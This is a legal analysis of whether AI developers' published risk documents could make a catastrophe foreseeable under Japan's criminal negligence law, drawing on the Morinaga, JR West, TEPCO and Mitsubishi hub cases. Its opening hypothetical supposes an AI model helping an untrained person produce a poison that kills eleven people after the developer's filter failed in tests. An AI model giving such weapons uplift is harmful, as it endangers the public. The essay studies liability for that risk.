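# Would AI developers' own published risk assessments make a catastrophe foreseeable under Japanese criminal negligence law?

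## The offence, the foreseeability requirement and the documents in question

Professional negligence causing death or injury is a crime under Article 211 of Japan's Penal Code. Prosecutors use it to charge individual engineers, managers and executives after train crashes, hospital errors, mass food poisonings and industrial accidents. To win a conviction, they must prove that the accused could have foreseen the harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents describing disasters that their products might help cause. The question is whether such a document makes a disaster foreseeable in the sense that Japanese criminal law requires.

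Suppose a man in Osaka with no scientific training uses an AI model made in California to work out how to produce a poison, and kills eleven people with it. Some months earlier, the developer had published a report in which its staff wrote that the model might help an untrained person make a chemical or biological weapon, and that the filter meant to prevent this had failed in some of their tests. The man is guilty of murder, but did anyone at the company also commit a crime? A prosecutor would lead with the report as proof that the company knew of the danger. Defence counsel would answer that the staff had warned of a general category of harm and had not foreseen this man, this poison or these victims.

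### What Article 211 punishes

A person commits the offence by failing to take the care their work requires and thereby killing or injuring someone. The maximum penalty is five years' imprisonment or a fine of one million yen, according to *過失により人を死傷させた罪について*, a Ministry of Justice (法務省) handout of the relevant provisions. Gross negligence carries the same penalty under the same article. Ordinary negligence carries only a fine, of up to 500,000 yen for a death or 300,000 yen for an injury, and prosecutors cannot proceed in an injury case without a complaint.

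Much therefore depends on the word "work", which Japanese courts read broadly. Sato (佐藤), in *刑法二一一条一項における業務上過失及び重大な過失の概念*, gives the usual definition: an activity that someone carries on repeatedly, by virtue of a position in social life, and that endangers life or limb. Even hobbies can qualify. Sato suspects that courts adopted this broad reading because they needed a way to punish careless drivers properly, as the penalties for ordinary negligence were very light and gross negligence entered the Code only after the war. People who build and release AI models plainly do so repeatedly and by virtue of their position. Whether the activity endangers life is more open to argument, although a developer that has published an assessment of how its model could kill people would find this awkward to contest.

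Article 211 applies only to natural persons. When the Japanese legislature wants to punish a company as well, it says so in the statute. The ministry's handout includes an example from the Fire Service Act, under which a court can fine both the employer and an employee who carelessly lets hazardous material leak from a plant and creates a danger of fire. Article 211 has no such clause, so the company in the Osaka case could not stand trial for the deaths. The defendants would have to be individuals, perhaps the chief executive, the head of safety or whoever approved the release.

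An employee whose job is to keep a product safe can commit the offence by failing to act. The Supreme Court's *Details of 2005 (A) 947* (2015), the English text of a 2008 decision, concerns a health ministry official whose job included preventing harm from medicines but who left dangerous products on sale and in use. The court held that the official had a personal duty to act, if necessary by consulting other divisions of the ministry and pressing the parties concerned to take steps. It found the official guilty under Article 211 for failing to do so.

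### The duty to foresee and the duty to avoid

Japanese lawyers recognise two duties of care, and criminal negligence requires a breach of both. Yamaguchi (2009) sets them out in *The Fundamental Principles of Criminal Law with Particular Focus on Negligence*. People must foresee the harm that their conduct may cause, so far as they reasonably can, and must take reasonable steps to prevent it. Yamaguchi adds a limit called the principle of trust, which allows people to rely on others to do their part properly unless there is reason to doubt them. In team-based medicine, for example, this principle narrows supervisors' criminal liability.

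The two duties are linked. Nobody can have a duty to take a precaution against something that nobody could foresee, and the precaution in question affects how much foresight the law demands. Maeda (前田, 2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a commentary on the Supreme Court's decision in the Fukushima case, writes that there must be enough foreseeability to justify imposing the duty to avoid. Scholars argued for decades about which of the two is the core of negligence. Maeda thinks the courts have always used both, as the case required, while weighing the value of the activity, the gravity and foreseeability of the possible harm, and how much protection the public expects.

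The strict standard is concrete foreseeability, which requires that the accused could have foreseen a specific harm and the main steps leading to it. A general sense of danger is not enough. In 1957 the criminal-law scholar Hideo Fujiki gave the example of someone who stores gunpowder that explodes and kills people. Everyone knows that gunpowder can explode, but it needs something to set it off. Fujiki therefore argued that the person storing it must have been able to foresee the outside circumstance that set it off.

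A case about powdered milk later prompted Fujiki to switch to the opposite view, the vague-apprehension theory (kigukan-setsu), and become its best-known advocate. Under this theory, a general sense of unease can be enough to require precautions.

### The Morinaga arsenic milk case

In 1955 infants in western Japan fell ill after drinking powdered milk made at Morinaga Milk's Tokushima factory. Shi (史, 2025), in *危惧感説の再検討*, a re-examination of the vague-apprehension theory, reports 49 dead and 725 injured. The factory had been adding disodium phosphate, a chemical used mostly for cleaning boilers, to help the powder dissolve. It bought an industrial grade from a local dealer. Nine deliveries were genuine, but between April and July the dealer supplied a different substance under the same name, a reprocessed waste product from an alumina plant, and the factory used it without testing it.

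Prosecutors charged the factory manager and the head of production, but the Tokushima District Court acquitted both in 1963. It reasoned that even the industrial grade of the chemical was safe, that the dealer had a good record, and that the two men were entitled to trust that the next delivery would match the earlier ones.

The Takamatsu High Court quashed the acquittals in 1966, although it agreed with the defence on many points. The prosecution had argued that industrial disodium phosphate sometimes contained dangerous amounts of arsenic, but the court found that it did not. Even under the worst manufacturing conditions then in use, the arsenic stayed below 0.03 per cent, a level harmless to infants in the quantities the factory used. The substance in the fatal deliveries contained at least 4.2 per cent arsenic, some 140 times as much, and was only 2 per cent disodium phosphate. Chemists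 had never studied the compound and struggled to find a Japanese name for it, and no one at the factory could have predicted that it would be delivered.

The court held that they could have predicted a much more ordinary problem, that goods sold commercially sometimes don't match their labels. Some wholesalers asked manufacturers for unmarked containers and labelled them themselves, so that customers could not bypass them and buy direct. Warehouse staff might also mix up chemicals when repacking them. According to Shi, the court reasoned that a sensible person hesitates to eat something that was not made as food, at least until they know where it came from, and it treated this slight unease as foreseeability. The danger might seldom materialise, but it was extremely easy to avoid. The factory could have ordered a grade with a guaranteed composition, as Morinaga's head office had already decided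 it should, or run a simple chemical test.

The defendants appealed. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in 1969, describing the core of the charge as the failure to specify a grade and to test. The case returned to the Tokushima district court, which in 1973 convicted only the head of production and sentenced him to three years. The court also stated the theory explicitly, saying that the accused need not have been able to foresee the whole causal process. It was enough to feel that some kind of danger, even one that nobody could specify, was too real to ignore.

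The Tokushima judges tied the precautions the law demands to how clearly the accused could foresee the harm. If the accused could foresee the chain of events in detail, the law might demand burdensome precautions, and if there was only general unease, it should demand light ones. But the judges made an exception for exceptionally grave harms, such as large explosions, train accidents and widespread poisoning, for which the law must demand more. An AI developer tried under that formula would be in a bad position, because the harms in its reports are among the gravest possible, and even a loosely worded warning might then require burdensome precautions.

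Fujiki drew on the Takamatsu judgment, and the Tokushima court adopted the main part of his theory almost unchanged. He was concerned with new technology and what he called unknown dangers. He argued that a person who knowingly enters unexplored territory should take precautions against surprises, because otherwise the victims suffer the consequences of the experiment. He set limits, at least in his earlier work. In one example, someone serves people a newly discovered species of fish without first feeding it to a cat. If the fish is poisonous and a cat would have shown it, the person is negligent. If even a test on monkeys would not have revealed the poison, there is no negligence. If the fish harms monkeys but not cats, negligence depends on whether the person had a duty to test it on monkeys, which Fujiki thought unnecessary unless the fish looked like a known poisonous one.

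Most of the criticism was of the reasoning, not the verdict. Kawahara's history of Japanese negligence theory, *「危険の予見可能性」及び「情報収集義務」概念登場に至る過失犯論史の探究* (川原, 2023), notes that many scholars accepted the conviction and that some wanted the factory manager convicted too. The manager had avoided conviction partly because he came from the administrative side of the company. Critics objected that, on this reasoning, senior people would be safest if they learned as little as possible about their own technology.

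The objection to the theory itself is that it has no natural limit. Almost everything people do in a modern society causes some unease, as Maeda pointed out in the 1970s, and narrowing that unease is hard to reconcile with a theory that starts from vagueness. Shi's reading of Fujiki's later work supports this objection. On that reading, the apprehension began as a fear for human life and health and ended as a fear that something might go wrong, by which point foreseeability limited almost nothing. Shi also doubts the sliding scale, because a court that can raise the burden whenever the harm is grave is in effect no longer matching precautions to foresight.

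### The electric scalpel case

The vague-apprehension theory did not last long in the courts. In 1970 surgeons at Hokkaido University's hospital operated on a small child using an electric scalpel, which cuts by passing current through the body and out through a metal plate. A nurse had plugged the scalpel's cable and the plate's cable into each other's sockets, and the child suffered a severe burn. The defence disputed this at the Sapporo High Court, suggesting that the tip of the scalpel might have touched an earthed object instead. The trial court had relied on the fact that the scalpel cut too weakly at first and then, partway through the operation, too strongly, from which it inferred that the nurse had noticed the mistake and switched the plugs.

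The High Court dismissed every appeal in 1976, leaving the nurse's conviction and the surgeon's acquittal in place. As Shi records, it expressly rejected the vague-apprehension theory, reasoning that negligence would have no limit if unease with no definite content could create a duty. The accused must have been able to foresee the particular kind of harm that the offence describes and the basic part of the causal chain leading to it.

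The nurse lost even under this stricter test. The operating theatre staff could not have explained the electrical cause of the burn, which was complicated and involved a second device attached to the patient. But the court required only that a nurse could foresee that wrongly connected cables might send an abnormal current through the patient and cause an injury.

The Supreme Court took a similar line in 2000 in a case about a railway tunnel fire. A lawyer's blog post, *鉄道トンネル内における電力ケーブルの接続工事を施工した業者につきトンネル内での火災発生の予見可能性が認められた事例* (Nakayama (中山), 2023), reproduces the decision. A qualified worker joining power cables left out one of the copper plates that should have carried stray current to earth. The current instead flowed into a part of the connector that was not meant to carry it, slowly burned a conducting path through that part and eventually started the fire. The court held that the fire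 was foreseeable even though the worker could not have foreseen that this path would form.

The requirement of "concrete" foreseeability is therefore less demanding than it sounds. Knowing that a thing is dangerous in general, as gunpowder is, is not enough, but the accused need not have understood the physics or, by analogy, the inner workings of a neural network. Kawahara, who calls concrete foreseeability the prevailing view, thinks the wide range between these two points is a real defect. The test becomes hard to apply when a long time passes between the act and the harm, when the product has left its maker's control, or when knowledge is spread between executives and staff. A released AI model can present all of these difficulties together, and Kawahara expects the inquiry to be extremely difficult in cases involving developers of self-learning technology.

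The Supreme Court has kept to the strict foreseeability requirement in the best-known recent prosecutions, which ended in the acquittal of the executives of the railway company JR West over the Fukuchiyama derailment and of the power company TEPCO over the Fukushima nuclear accident. Maeda reads the TEPCO decision of March 2025 as confirming again that vague apprehension is not enough to establish a duty of care.

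Parts of Fujiki's thinking survive in a milder form, though. Shi describes a group of scholars, including Takaaki Matsumiya, who hold that a person with grounds for unease must investigate. On their view, the specific danger counts as concretely foreseeable if a proper investigation would have revealed it, and there is no negligence if the investigation would have revealed nothing. Shi notes that some recent judgments mention ideas of this sort. A prosecutor could argue that a developer's published warning, even if too general to count as foresight, obliged the company to investigate further. It is unknown whether a court would accept that argument.

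### When the developer is abroad

Most of the developers in question make their decisions outside Japan. Article 1 of the *Penal Code* (1907), in the government's English version on Japanese Law Translation, applies the Code to anyone who commits a crime within Japanese territory, whatever their nationality. On the standard reading, a crime takes place in Japan if any part of it does, including the result. Death or injury is an element of the Article 211 offence, so if an engineer in San Francisco makes a careless decision and people die in Osaka as a result, the offence took place in Japan.

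Japanese law offers almost no basis for prosecution if the harm happens outside Japan. The Code lists the crimes it punishes when someone commits them wholly abroad. One list applies to everyone and consists mainly of offences against the state and its currency. Another applies to Japanese nationals, and a third to foreigners who harm Japanese nationals. The second and third include murder and intentional injury, but Article 211 is on none of the lists. It therefore would not cover a Japanese tourist's death in Paris caused by the same model, or harm abroad caused by the carelessness of a Japanese engineer working there. The Code also covers certain offences committed abroad by Japanese public employees, such as bribery and abuse of authority, and crimes governed by a treaty, which are unlikely to include ordinary negligence.

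Even with jurisdiction, Japanese prosecutors would need the accused to come to Japan or be handed over by another country. Under Article 5, a final foreign judgment does not prevent punishment in Japan for the same act, although a sentence already served abroad reduces or cancels the Japanese one.

### The documents

Five kinds of document could end up in the prosecutor's file.

- A public statement is anything the company or its leaders say openly about risk, for instance in an interview, a blog post or testimony to a legislature.
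- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.
- A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a particular model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards (the measures that lower the risk, such as a filter that blocks requests about biological weapons).
- A risk report is a periodic published assessment of the catastrophic risk from all of a developer's models.
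- A securities filing is a disclosure to a financial regulator, in which a company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks to its business.

These documents differ in how closely they bear on any one accident. A chief executive's remark that AI might endanger humanity resembles the knowledge that gunpowder explodes. A system card is closer to the crossed cables, because it may contain a threat model, which describes how an AI system could lead to serious harm, and a record of the safeguards that failed along that path.

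Japanese scholars have begun to write about the criminal liability of AI developers, but they have started from physical products. Hihara's doctoral thesis on the liability of users and producers, *AIの利活用における刑法上の諸問題* (日原, 2023), opens with surgical robots, factory robots and self-driving cars. No Japanese court has ruled on any of the five kinds of document as evidence of what an AI developer could foresee.

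## The questions the Supreme Court asked in the TEPCO and JR West cases

Two Supreme Court decisions give the closest guidance on how much executives must know about a danger before a court will treat a disaster as foreseeable. One arose from the derailment of a JR West commuter train in 2005, and the other from the nuclear accident at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. In both cases, public prosecutors declined to charge the most senior executives, but a citizens' panel that reviews such decisions voted twice to indict them. Court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted the executives and lost at trial, on appeal and in the Supreme Court.

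### The curve at Amagasaki

On 25 April 2005, a driver on JR West's Fukuchiyama Line took a rapid train into a curve at Amagasaki, near Osaka, at about 115 km/h, where the speed limit was 70 km/h. The train derailed and crashed into an apartment building, killing the driver and 106 passengers, as The Japan Times (2017) reported when the case ended.

JR West had tightened the curve less than ten years earlier, when it rearranged the tracks at Amagasaki station so that trains could run through to a new line. It cut the curve's radius from 600 metres to 304 and its speed limit from 95 km/h to 70. According to the indictment, a rush-hour rapid train would now overturn there at between 105 and 110 km/h, yet the speed limit on the straight track leading up to it was 120. The company had also added many more rapid trains to the timetable, which gave drivers a reason to brake late.

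An automatic train stop, which picks up signals from equipment on the track and can apply the brakes if the driver does not, could have slowed the train. Japanese railways installed the device across the country after a serious accident in 1962, when a train ran through a stop signal. In 1987 they began to introduce versions that also checked a train's speed, which made the device useful on curves.

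The prosecution charged three former presidents of JR West who had served in succession. It argued that each should have told the head of the railway division to fit an automatic stop at this curve, because they knew or could easily have found out that the company had rebuilt the curve and was running more rapid trains over it. It said they also knew or could have learned that JR West was already fitting stops on curves with a radius under 450 metres, and that speeding trains had derailed on other companies' curves.

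The Supreme Court of Japan (2017) upheld the acquittals on 12 June. No law at the time required railways to fit automatic stops on curves, and most had not. Apart from JR West, only two companies in the JR group and 13 of 113 private railways had fitted any, each by its own criteria. After the accident, the transport ministry adopted a measure of overturning risk under which this curve needed a stop. No railway in Japan had used that measure before the accident to decide which curves to equip.

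JR West also had more than 2,000 curves with a radius of 300 metres or less, and nobody in the company had identified this one as more dangerous than the rest. The company's rules left decisions about curves to the head of the railway division, so the presidents rarely saw information about individual curves. The Court therefore concluded that the presidents could not have recognised this curve as one where a derailment was especially likely.

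### Why "a speeding train will derail" was not enough

As a fallback, the prosecution argued more simply that the presidents surely knew a train would derail if its driver entered a curve far too fast. It took this reasoning from a series of hotel fire cases, in which the Supreme Court had upheld convictions because the accused could foresee that guests might die once a fire broke out.

The Court did not deny that the presidents knew this, but it held that their knowledge could not create a duty to order an automatic stop for this curve when no law required automatic stops on curves and most railways had none.

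Justice Onuki explained why in a supplementary opinion. A driver may fail to brake on any curve. If knowing that were enough to create a duty, criminal law would require JR West to equip all of its many curves with automatic stops, even though no regulator had asked it to. He thought that excessive. He wrote that the degree of foreseeability required depends on the facts and on the precaution that the accused allegedly failed to take. These men were on trial for not ordering an automatic stop at one particular curve, so the prosecution had to show that they could foresee a danger specific to that curve. The rebuilding and the new timetable did not show this, because thousands of other curves were even tighter.

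He distinguished the hotel fires because the law already required the fire precautions and the accused knew that they were missing. He also noted that JR West was fitting automatic stops along the whole line, including this curve, work it finished in June 2005, about two months after the accident. He therefore saw no sign that the presidents had knowingly put the work off or had some reason to avoid learning of the danger. That last remark suggests that deliberate ignorance might have counted against them.

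An AI executive who has said only that powerful models could be misused is, by analogy, in much the same position as the railway presidents. But the court's reasoning relied heavily on the large number of curves, and an AI developer may have only a handful of advanced models on the market. In *福知山線列車脱線転覆事故最高裁決定*, a commentary on the decision, Okabe (岡部, 2018) points out that the hotel cases concerned fire safety in a single building, where it was not unreasonable to expect full protection. A developer with one leading model and one set of safeguards arguably resembles the hotel owner more than the railway president.

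The absence of regulation would not be a complete defence either. Okabe cites the Supreme Court's 1990 decision on the Sennichi Building fire, which found a duty to take every possible step to stop a fire from spreading, whether or not a statute required it.

Scholars disagree about whether the JR West decision rejected the vague-apprehension theory. Matsumiya thinks it did, because the Court would not accept foreseeability that depended on a driver first doing something wrong. Okabe thinks the Court applied the theory correctly. On this view, foreseeability worth 20 points can support a precaution worth 20 points, but not one worth 60. JR West knew in a general way that a speeding train might derail, which supported only the 20-point precaution it was already taking, fitting automatic stops one line at a time. Requiring the company to prioritize this curve would have taken a much more specific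 warning.

Both readings lead to the same acquittal, but they differ on whether a developer's published warning would create a duty. A general warning creates none if Matsumiya is right, but if Okabe is right it creates a modest one, and a company that did nothing could still be at fault.

As after the Morinaga case, critics complained that the result favours people who don't look for risks. JR West had not analysed which of its curves were most likely to overturn a train, and its presidents were acquitted partly because nobody had told them. Maeda (前田, 2017), in *ＪＲ西日本脱線転覆事故と死傷結果の予見可能性*, finds this criticism fairly persuasive, and suggests that the operator of something as dangerous as a nuclear plant might well be guilty of negligence if it had run no simulations of earthquakes or tsunamis and had no department gathering information about them. The courts answered that a railway has a demanding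 responsibility to research accidents, but that this responsibility belongs to the company and not to the individuals on trial. Maeda accepts that, as the law stands, prosecutors must still prove enough foreseeability to give each of the accused a duty of their own.

### The tsunami forecast and the 15.7-metre calculation

TEPCO's executives had far more to go on, because engineers had run simulations for their own plant.

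In July 2002, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a forecast for the Japan Trench, off the north-eastern coast. Its experts treated a strip of seabed about 800 kilometres long as a single zone. They concluded that an earthquake like the one that struck the Sanriku coast in 1896 could happen anywhere in it, with a tsunami magnitude of around 8.2. Tsunami magnitude rates an earthquake by the height of the waves it produces. They put the probability of such an earthquake at about 20 per cent within 30 years.

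That figure was for the whole zone, where the experts had counted three such earthquakes in 400 years, or one every 133 years on average. Each would rupture only about 200 of the zone's 800 kilometres, so any given stretch would rupture about once every 530 years on average. That is a probability of about 6 per cent in 30 years.

Five months before the forecast, a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published the method that nuclear operators used to work out how large a tsunami their plants should withstand. It started from tsunamis that had already happened. It had no reliable record of one starting in the trench off Fukushima, so it put no source there. By this method the water at Fukushima Daiichi would reach 5.7 metres at most. The buildings housing reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground at 10 metres. (All these heights are measured from a reference level at the nearby port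 of Onahama.)

In 2008 an engineering affiliate of TEPCO took the model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it south to the sea off Fukushima and applied the engineers' method. The highest calculated tsunami height was 15.707 metres, at the southern edge of the site.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the plant's 10-metre-high ground. The plant lost all power, the cores of three reactors overheated, and hydrogen explosions wrecked two reactor buildings. The charge concerned 13 people injured by the explosions and 44 people from hospitals and care homes who died because of the evacuation.

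### Why the forecast did not show a realistic possibility

The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) dismissed the prosecution's appeal on 5 March. It agreed with the lower courts that the forecast was not the kind of information that would make people running the plant recognise a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above 10 metres. Its reasons were that the forecast lacked positive support that experts generally accepted, the Headquarters itself had little confidence in it, and the authorities had not fully adopted it.

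The Supreme Court asked only whether the High Court's ruling was unreasonable. It did not decide afresh whether the executives should have acted. The High Court had asked whether the prosecution had proved its case beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court's decision is therefore weaker authority than it looks for any claim that a forecast of this quality can never be enough. The Tokyo High Court's judgment (2023) gives the detailed reasoning.

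The High Court found that the forecast gave hardly any explanation for treating the whole strip as one zone. The experts had written that there were too few past earthquakes to say that this type happened only off Sanriku, so it might happen anywhere along the same plate boundary. The judges saw this as an unwillingness to rule out such an earthquake rather than a finding that one was likely. Several papers had described differences between the northern and southern seabed that seemed to affect where such earthquakes occurred. In 2002 a TEPCO engineer emailed one of the experts to ask for the committee's reasons. The expert replied only that opinion had been divided and the committee had concluded that such an earthquake could happen anywhere.

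The prosecution pointed to two surveys. In 2004 five seismologists weighed the view that these earthquakes could happen anywhere in the zone against the view that they could not, and gave the first an average weight of 0.62. In 2009 eleven experts gave two versions of the "anywhere" view an average combined weight of 0.65. The High Court was not persuaded, because the answers varied widely, the respondents may have understood the questions differently, and the organisers had not followed the procedure that American guidance recommends for establishing what a scientific community thinks. A prosecutor who relied on a survey of AI researchers could expect similar objections.

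In March 2003 the Headquarters graded the reliability of its forecasts from A to D. The forecast at issue got an A for the size of the earthquake, but a C, meaning "somewhat low", for its location and probability. The prosecution argued that the C for location meant only that nobody could say where in the zone the earthquake would strike. The High Court thought that a reader would take the two C grades together as a sign of quite low reliability.

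**Adoption.** In 2006 the government's Central Disaster Management Council left earthquakes off the coast of Fukushima out of its planning. Fukushima and Ibaraki prefectures had not used the forecast in their flood maps, and the nuclear regulator had classed a 2009 update as only "reference information". Another utility, Tohoku Electric, had not used the forecast to check its plant at Onagawa. The prosecution replied that the regulator had followed TEPCO's lead and that Tohoku Electric had made the same mistake as TEPCO. The High Court rejected this argument as reasoning backwards from the disaster.

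The calculation could be no more reliable than the forecast it was based on. The High Court observed that the engineers' method was designed for earthquake sources with good data, and that using it with a speculative source only increased the uncertainty. The 15.707 figure was given to three decimal places, but it rested on an assumption that was not part of the method.

TEPCO had also tried to estimate the probability of such a tsunami. A study it received in 2004 put the chance of water above 10 metres at slightly less than 1 in 100,000 a year. In 2006, a government panel proposed limits of about 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor core and 1 in 100,000 for failure of the containment around it. The High Court thought the 2004 method immature, but said that even on its figures the risk was broadly tolerable by the standards of the time. An updated study, which TEPCO received on 28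 March 2011, seventeen days after the tsunami, put the chance at slightly less than 1 in 10,000 a year.

The High Court did say that the forecast carried weight that nobody could ignore, and that nuclear operators should have examined it carefully. In 2008, a seismologist had told TEPCO that it would need positive evidence to justify disregarding the forecast. But a criminal court cannot apply that test, because it reverses the burden of proof by making the executives show that the forecast was wrong. The prosecution had to show that the forecast was good enough.

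### What each executive had heard

By 2025, two executives, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, were still on trial. Muto had been deputy head and later head of the nuclear division, which Takekuro had run before him. The case against Tsunehisa Katsumata, a former president and chairman, ended when he died in October 2024. The High Court had looked at each man's knowledge separately.

Muto knew the most. On 10 June 2008 his staff told him about the 15.7-metre result. They said the forecast was unreliable and gave no clear basis for its zone, but that they would probably have to use it in a safety review because some of the experts involved wanted them to. At a second meeting on 31 July he learned that an offshore breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen and take at least four years. He decided that TEPCO would ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and would then build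 whatever defences the answer required. In the meantime, the safety review would use the existing method. His staff consulted outside experts about the plan, and in the end nobody objected.

Takekuro heard about the plan in August 2008 and about the 15.7-metre figure the following spring, along with the same doubts. Katsumata had only heard an official say at a meeting in February 2009 that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres might come.

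The prosecution argued that the executives should have kept track of the Society's work and gathered more information themselves. The High Court disagreed, because Muto had questioned his staff about the forecast and commissioned a study, and a large company has to divide its work. Demanding more would have required TEPCO to find support that the forecast itself lacked, and to do so before the experts had finished. The ruling weakens the view, described earlier, that grounds for unease create a duty to investigate, but it doesn't rule that view out, because these executives had ordered an investigation. The court's reasoning would be harder to apply to an AI executive who read a troubling test result and asked nobody to follow it up.

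### Shutdown as the only precaution

The prosecution's choice of precaution may have helped the executives' defence more than anything else. The prosecution argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant down until it had finished several protective measures: a seawall, barriers at the openings of buildings, watertight doors for rooms with vital equipment, and backup equipment on high ground. Before the trial, its lawyers had said they would not argue that TEPCO could have finished all of these in time. The courts therefore asked whether the executives could foresee the tsunami clearly enough to have a duty to shut the plant down.

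The High Court held that shutting down the plant was a drastic step and so required a high degree of foreseeability. TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity, and the plant produced a substantial part of it, so the company could not shut the plant down for vague reasons. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling and its legal assessment. Justice Kusano agreed with the result but suggested that prosecutors might instead have charged the executives with failing to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the government.

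In TEPCO, the Court weighed costs and benefits, as Maeda observes in the 2025 commentary, although the prosecution had argued that the public expects absolute safety from a nuclear plant. Some scholars similarly argue that no level of risk is acceptable when an accident would be irreparable. The Court's approach differs sharply from the exception that the Tokushima judges made for the gravest harms in the Morinaga case. After TEPCO, a prosecutor cannot assume that the scale of an AI catastrophe makes up for a weak forecast of it.

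### The critics' objection

The critics' best argument is that the courts required enough foreseeability to justify the most expensive precaution, then acquitted executives who had taken no precautions. If the foreseeability required depends on how burdensome the precaution is, a forecast too weak to justify closing a power station might still justify fitting watertight doors. In *福島原発事故刑事裁判の被害者意見陳述を終えて*, Kaido (海渡, 2019), a lawyer for the victims, argued that TEPCO's own tsunami engineers all agreed that the company needed defences based on the forecast. In *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC accuses the executives of delaying and rejecting measures that employees had asked for.

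The Tokyo District Court once took a similar view in a civil case brought by shareholders. In 2022 it ordered former TEPCO directors to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The court treated the forecast as scientifically credible because leading researchers had produced it after careful discussion, and held that the directors should have quickly ordered at least stopgap defences. Maeda (前田, 2023), in *東電原発事故刑事控訴審*, identifies these stopgaps as the biggest difference between the civil and criminal judgments.

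The High Court answered in the criminal case that nobody had proved such defences would have worked. In the 2008 simulation the water came mainly from the south, so TEPCO would have built walls there and none in front of reactors 1 to 4. The real tsunami came from the east. Even with no seawall, the simulated wave would have left water about a metre deep around the turbine buildings. According to a later reconstruction, the real one would have left four or five metres or more even if TEPCO had built the walls, so doors designed for one metre of water might not have held.

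TEPCO told the regulator in April 2007 that it would look into waterproofing some of its equipment. The work stalled when an earthquake damaged another of its plants that July and staff moved to other tasks. The High Court still found no evidence that anyone before 2011 knew how to design a complete system that would have survived the tsunami.

This reply is convincing about causation, but it doesn't settle whether the forecast was good enough to require a precaution cheaper than shutdown. The prosecution was also at a disadvantage. TEPCO had not designed any doors for a large tsunami, so no one could show how strong they would have been, and in a criminal trial the accused gets the benefit of that doubt. Under the same reasoning, the accused would be at much greater risk of conviction if a cheap precaution would plainly have worked.

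The civil judgment no longer helps the critics much, because the Tokyo High Court cancelled the award in June 2025. The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, called the ruling "fundamentally flawed" and said the shareholders would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### Four questions

The reasoning in both Supreme Court decisions comes down to four questions, though neither decision sets out a numbered test. The choice of precaution affects all four, because a more burdensome precaution requires a clearer and better-supported warning.

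1. How specific was the warning? Did it concern the particular danger that caused the harm, like a calculation for one power station, or a general one, like the knowledge that speeding trains derail?
2. How much weight did it carry? What evidence supported it, how confident were the people who issued it, and had regulators and other companies acted on it?
3. Who knew of it? What had each of the accused heard, with what caveats, and what would their job normally have brought to their attention?
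4. Which precaution did it call for? How burdensome was the step that the accused allegedly failed to take, did the law or common practice require it, and would it have prevented the harm?

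## Cases that turned on what the company already knew

Courts acquitted the JR West presidents and the TEPCO executives because the warnings they received were too general or too poorly supported. Prosecutors have had more success when the accused had a record of the same product failing or knew that a particular safeguard was missing. AI developers keep similar records, such as incident logs and results of tests in which a safeguard failed.

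### Sixteen broken wheel hubs

On 10 January 2002 a front wheel came off a Mitsubishi Motors truck in Yokohama. It struck and killed a 29-year-old woman on the pavement and slightly injured two children with her. The hub, the metal part that joins the wheel to the axle, had split right through. It was the fortieth Mitsubishi hub to break this way in less than ten years. Roadworthiness inspections did not cover hubs, which people in the trade called "lifetime" parts because they were supposed to outlast the vehicle.

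The Supreme Court of Japan (2012) upheld the convictions of the head of Mitsubishi's quality assurance department and a group leader in the department. The case concerned what the two knew in 1999, when they dealt with the sixteenth failure.

The group leader had also handled the first hub failure, in 1992, and had given it the highest importance rating but filed it as confidential. Mitsubishi kept two sets of quality records, showing one to transport ministry inspectors and hiding the other, partly to avoid recalls. Its staff investigated the broken hub for a year without establishing the cause. The company still had to give the truck's owner an explanation, so it adopted its design department's hypothesis that the hub had worn down because of the owner's poor maintenance. Mitsubishi gave the same explanation for the next fourteen failures without testing the strength of the hubs. In one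 of those cases the hub had worn by no more than a tenth of a millimetre.

In June 1999, a bus carrying passengers on a motorway in Hiroshima Prefecture had the sixteenth failure. The driver stopped it safely, and the ministry asked Mitsubishi to find the cause. The group leader drafted a reply saying that there had been no similar failures and that no action was needed. The department head, who knew of others, approved it.

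The defence argued that neither defendant could have suspected the design, since the hub on the bus was in fact badly worn. The Court disagreed, because Mitsubishi had never confirmed the strength of these hubs in road tests, and a part that was never supposed to break had broken sixteen times in seven years. The company had also treated the failures as serious enough to hide. The Court dismissed the wear theory as a mere hypothesis that considered only causes that were the customers' fault. The hub met an industry design standard on paper, but that was not enough, because eight hubs of that model had already broken. By analogy, an AI developer could not rely on a good test score if its own logs recorded the same safeguard failing in use.

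A well-founded suspicion that the hubs were too weak was enough to oblige the two accused to have the cause of the breakages investigated thoroughly, answer the ministry accurately and, if the suspicion remained, start the recall process. They did not need to be sure that the hubs were too weak or know why they broke. Someone else made the final decision on a recall, but the accused could have started the process. The Court gave weight to the fact that only Mitsubishi had the information, so nobody outside the company could act on it. A developer that publishes its failures is in a better position on this point, because outsiders can see them too.

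Justice Tahara dissented. More than 220,000 vehicles had hubs of the kinds the company later recalled, so sixteen failures in seven years came to about one a year for every 100,000 vehicles. He thought such a low rate pointed to bad maintenance or extreme use, and that the engineering evidence was far too weak to show a defect. He would have sent the case back for retrial. An AI developer whose filter had failed in a handful of conversations out of many millions would no doubt make a similar argument. The majority relied on the fact that hubs were not supposed to break at all, and did not discuss the failure rate. The majority's reasoning is harder to apply to a filter that its developer has always described as imperfect.

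The Supreme Court also corrected the Tokyo High Court on causation. It held that because the duty was to prevent breaks caused by weak hubs, the prosecution had to show that a weak hub had caused this one. The High Court had thought this unnecessary because a recall would have prevented the death whatever the cause of the break. The Supreme Court was satisfied that a weak hub was the cause, partly because road tests after the accident had measured stresses of more than 630 megapascals in a hub whose fatigue limit was 432. The company that had taken over the truck business had also admitted the weakness in a 2004 recall notice. If prosecutors charged an AI developer's staff with ignoring a particular weakness, they would likewise have to prove that this weakness had contributed to the deaths.

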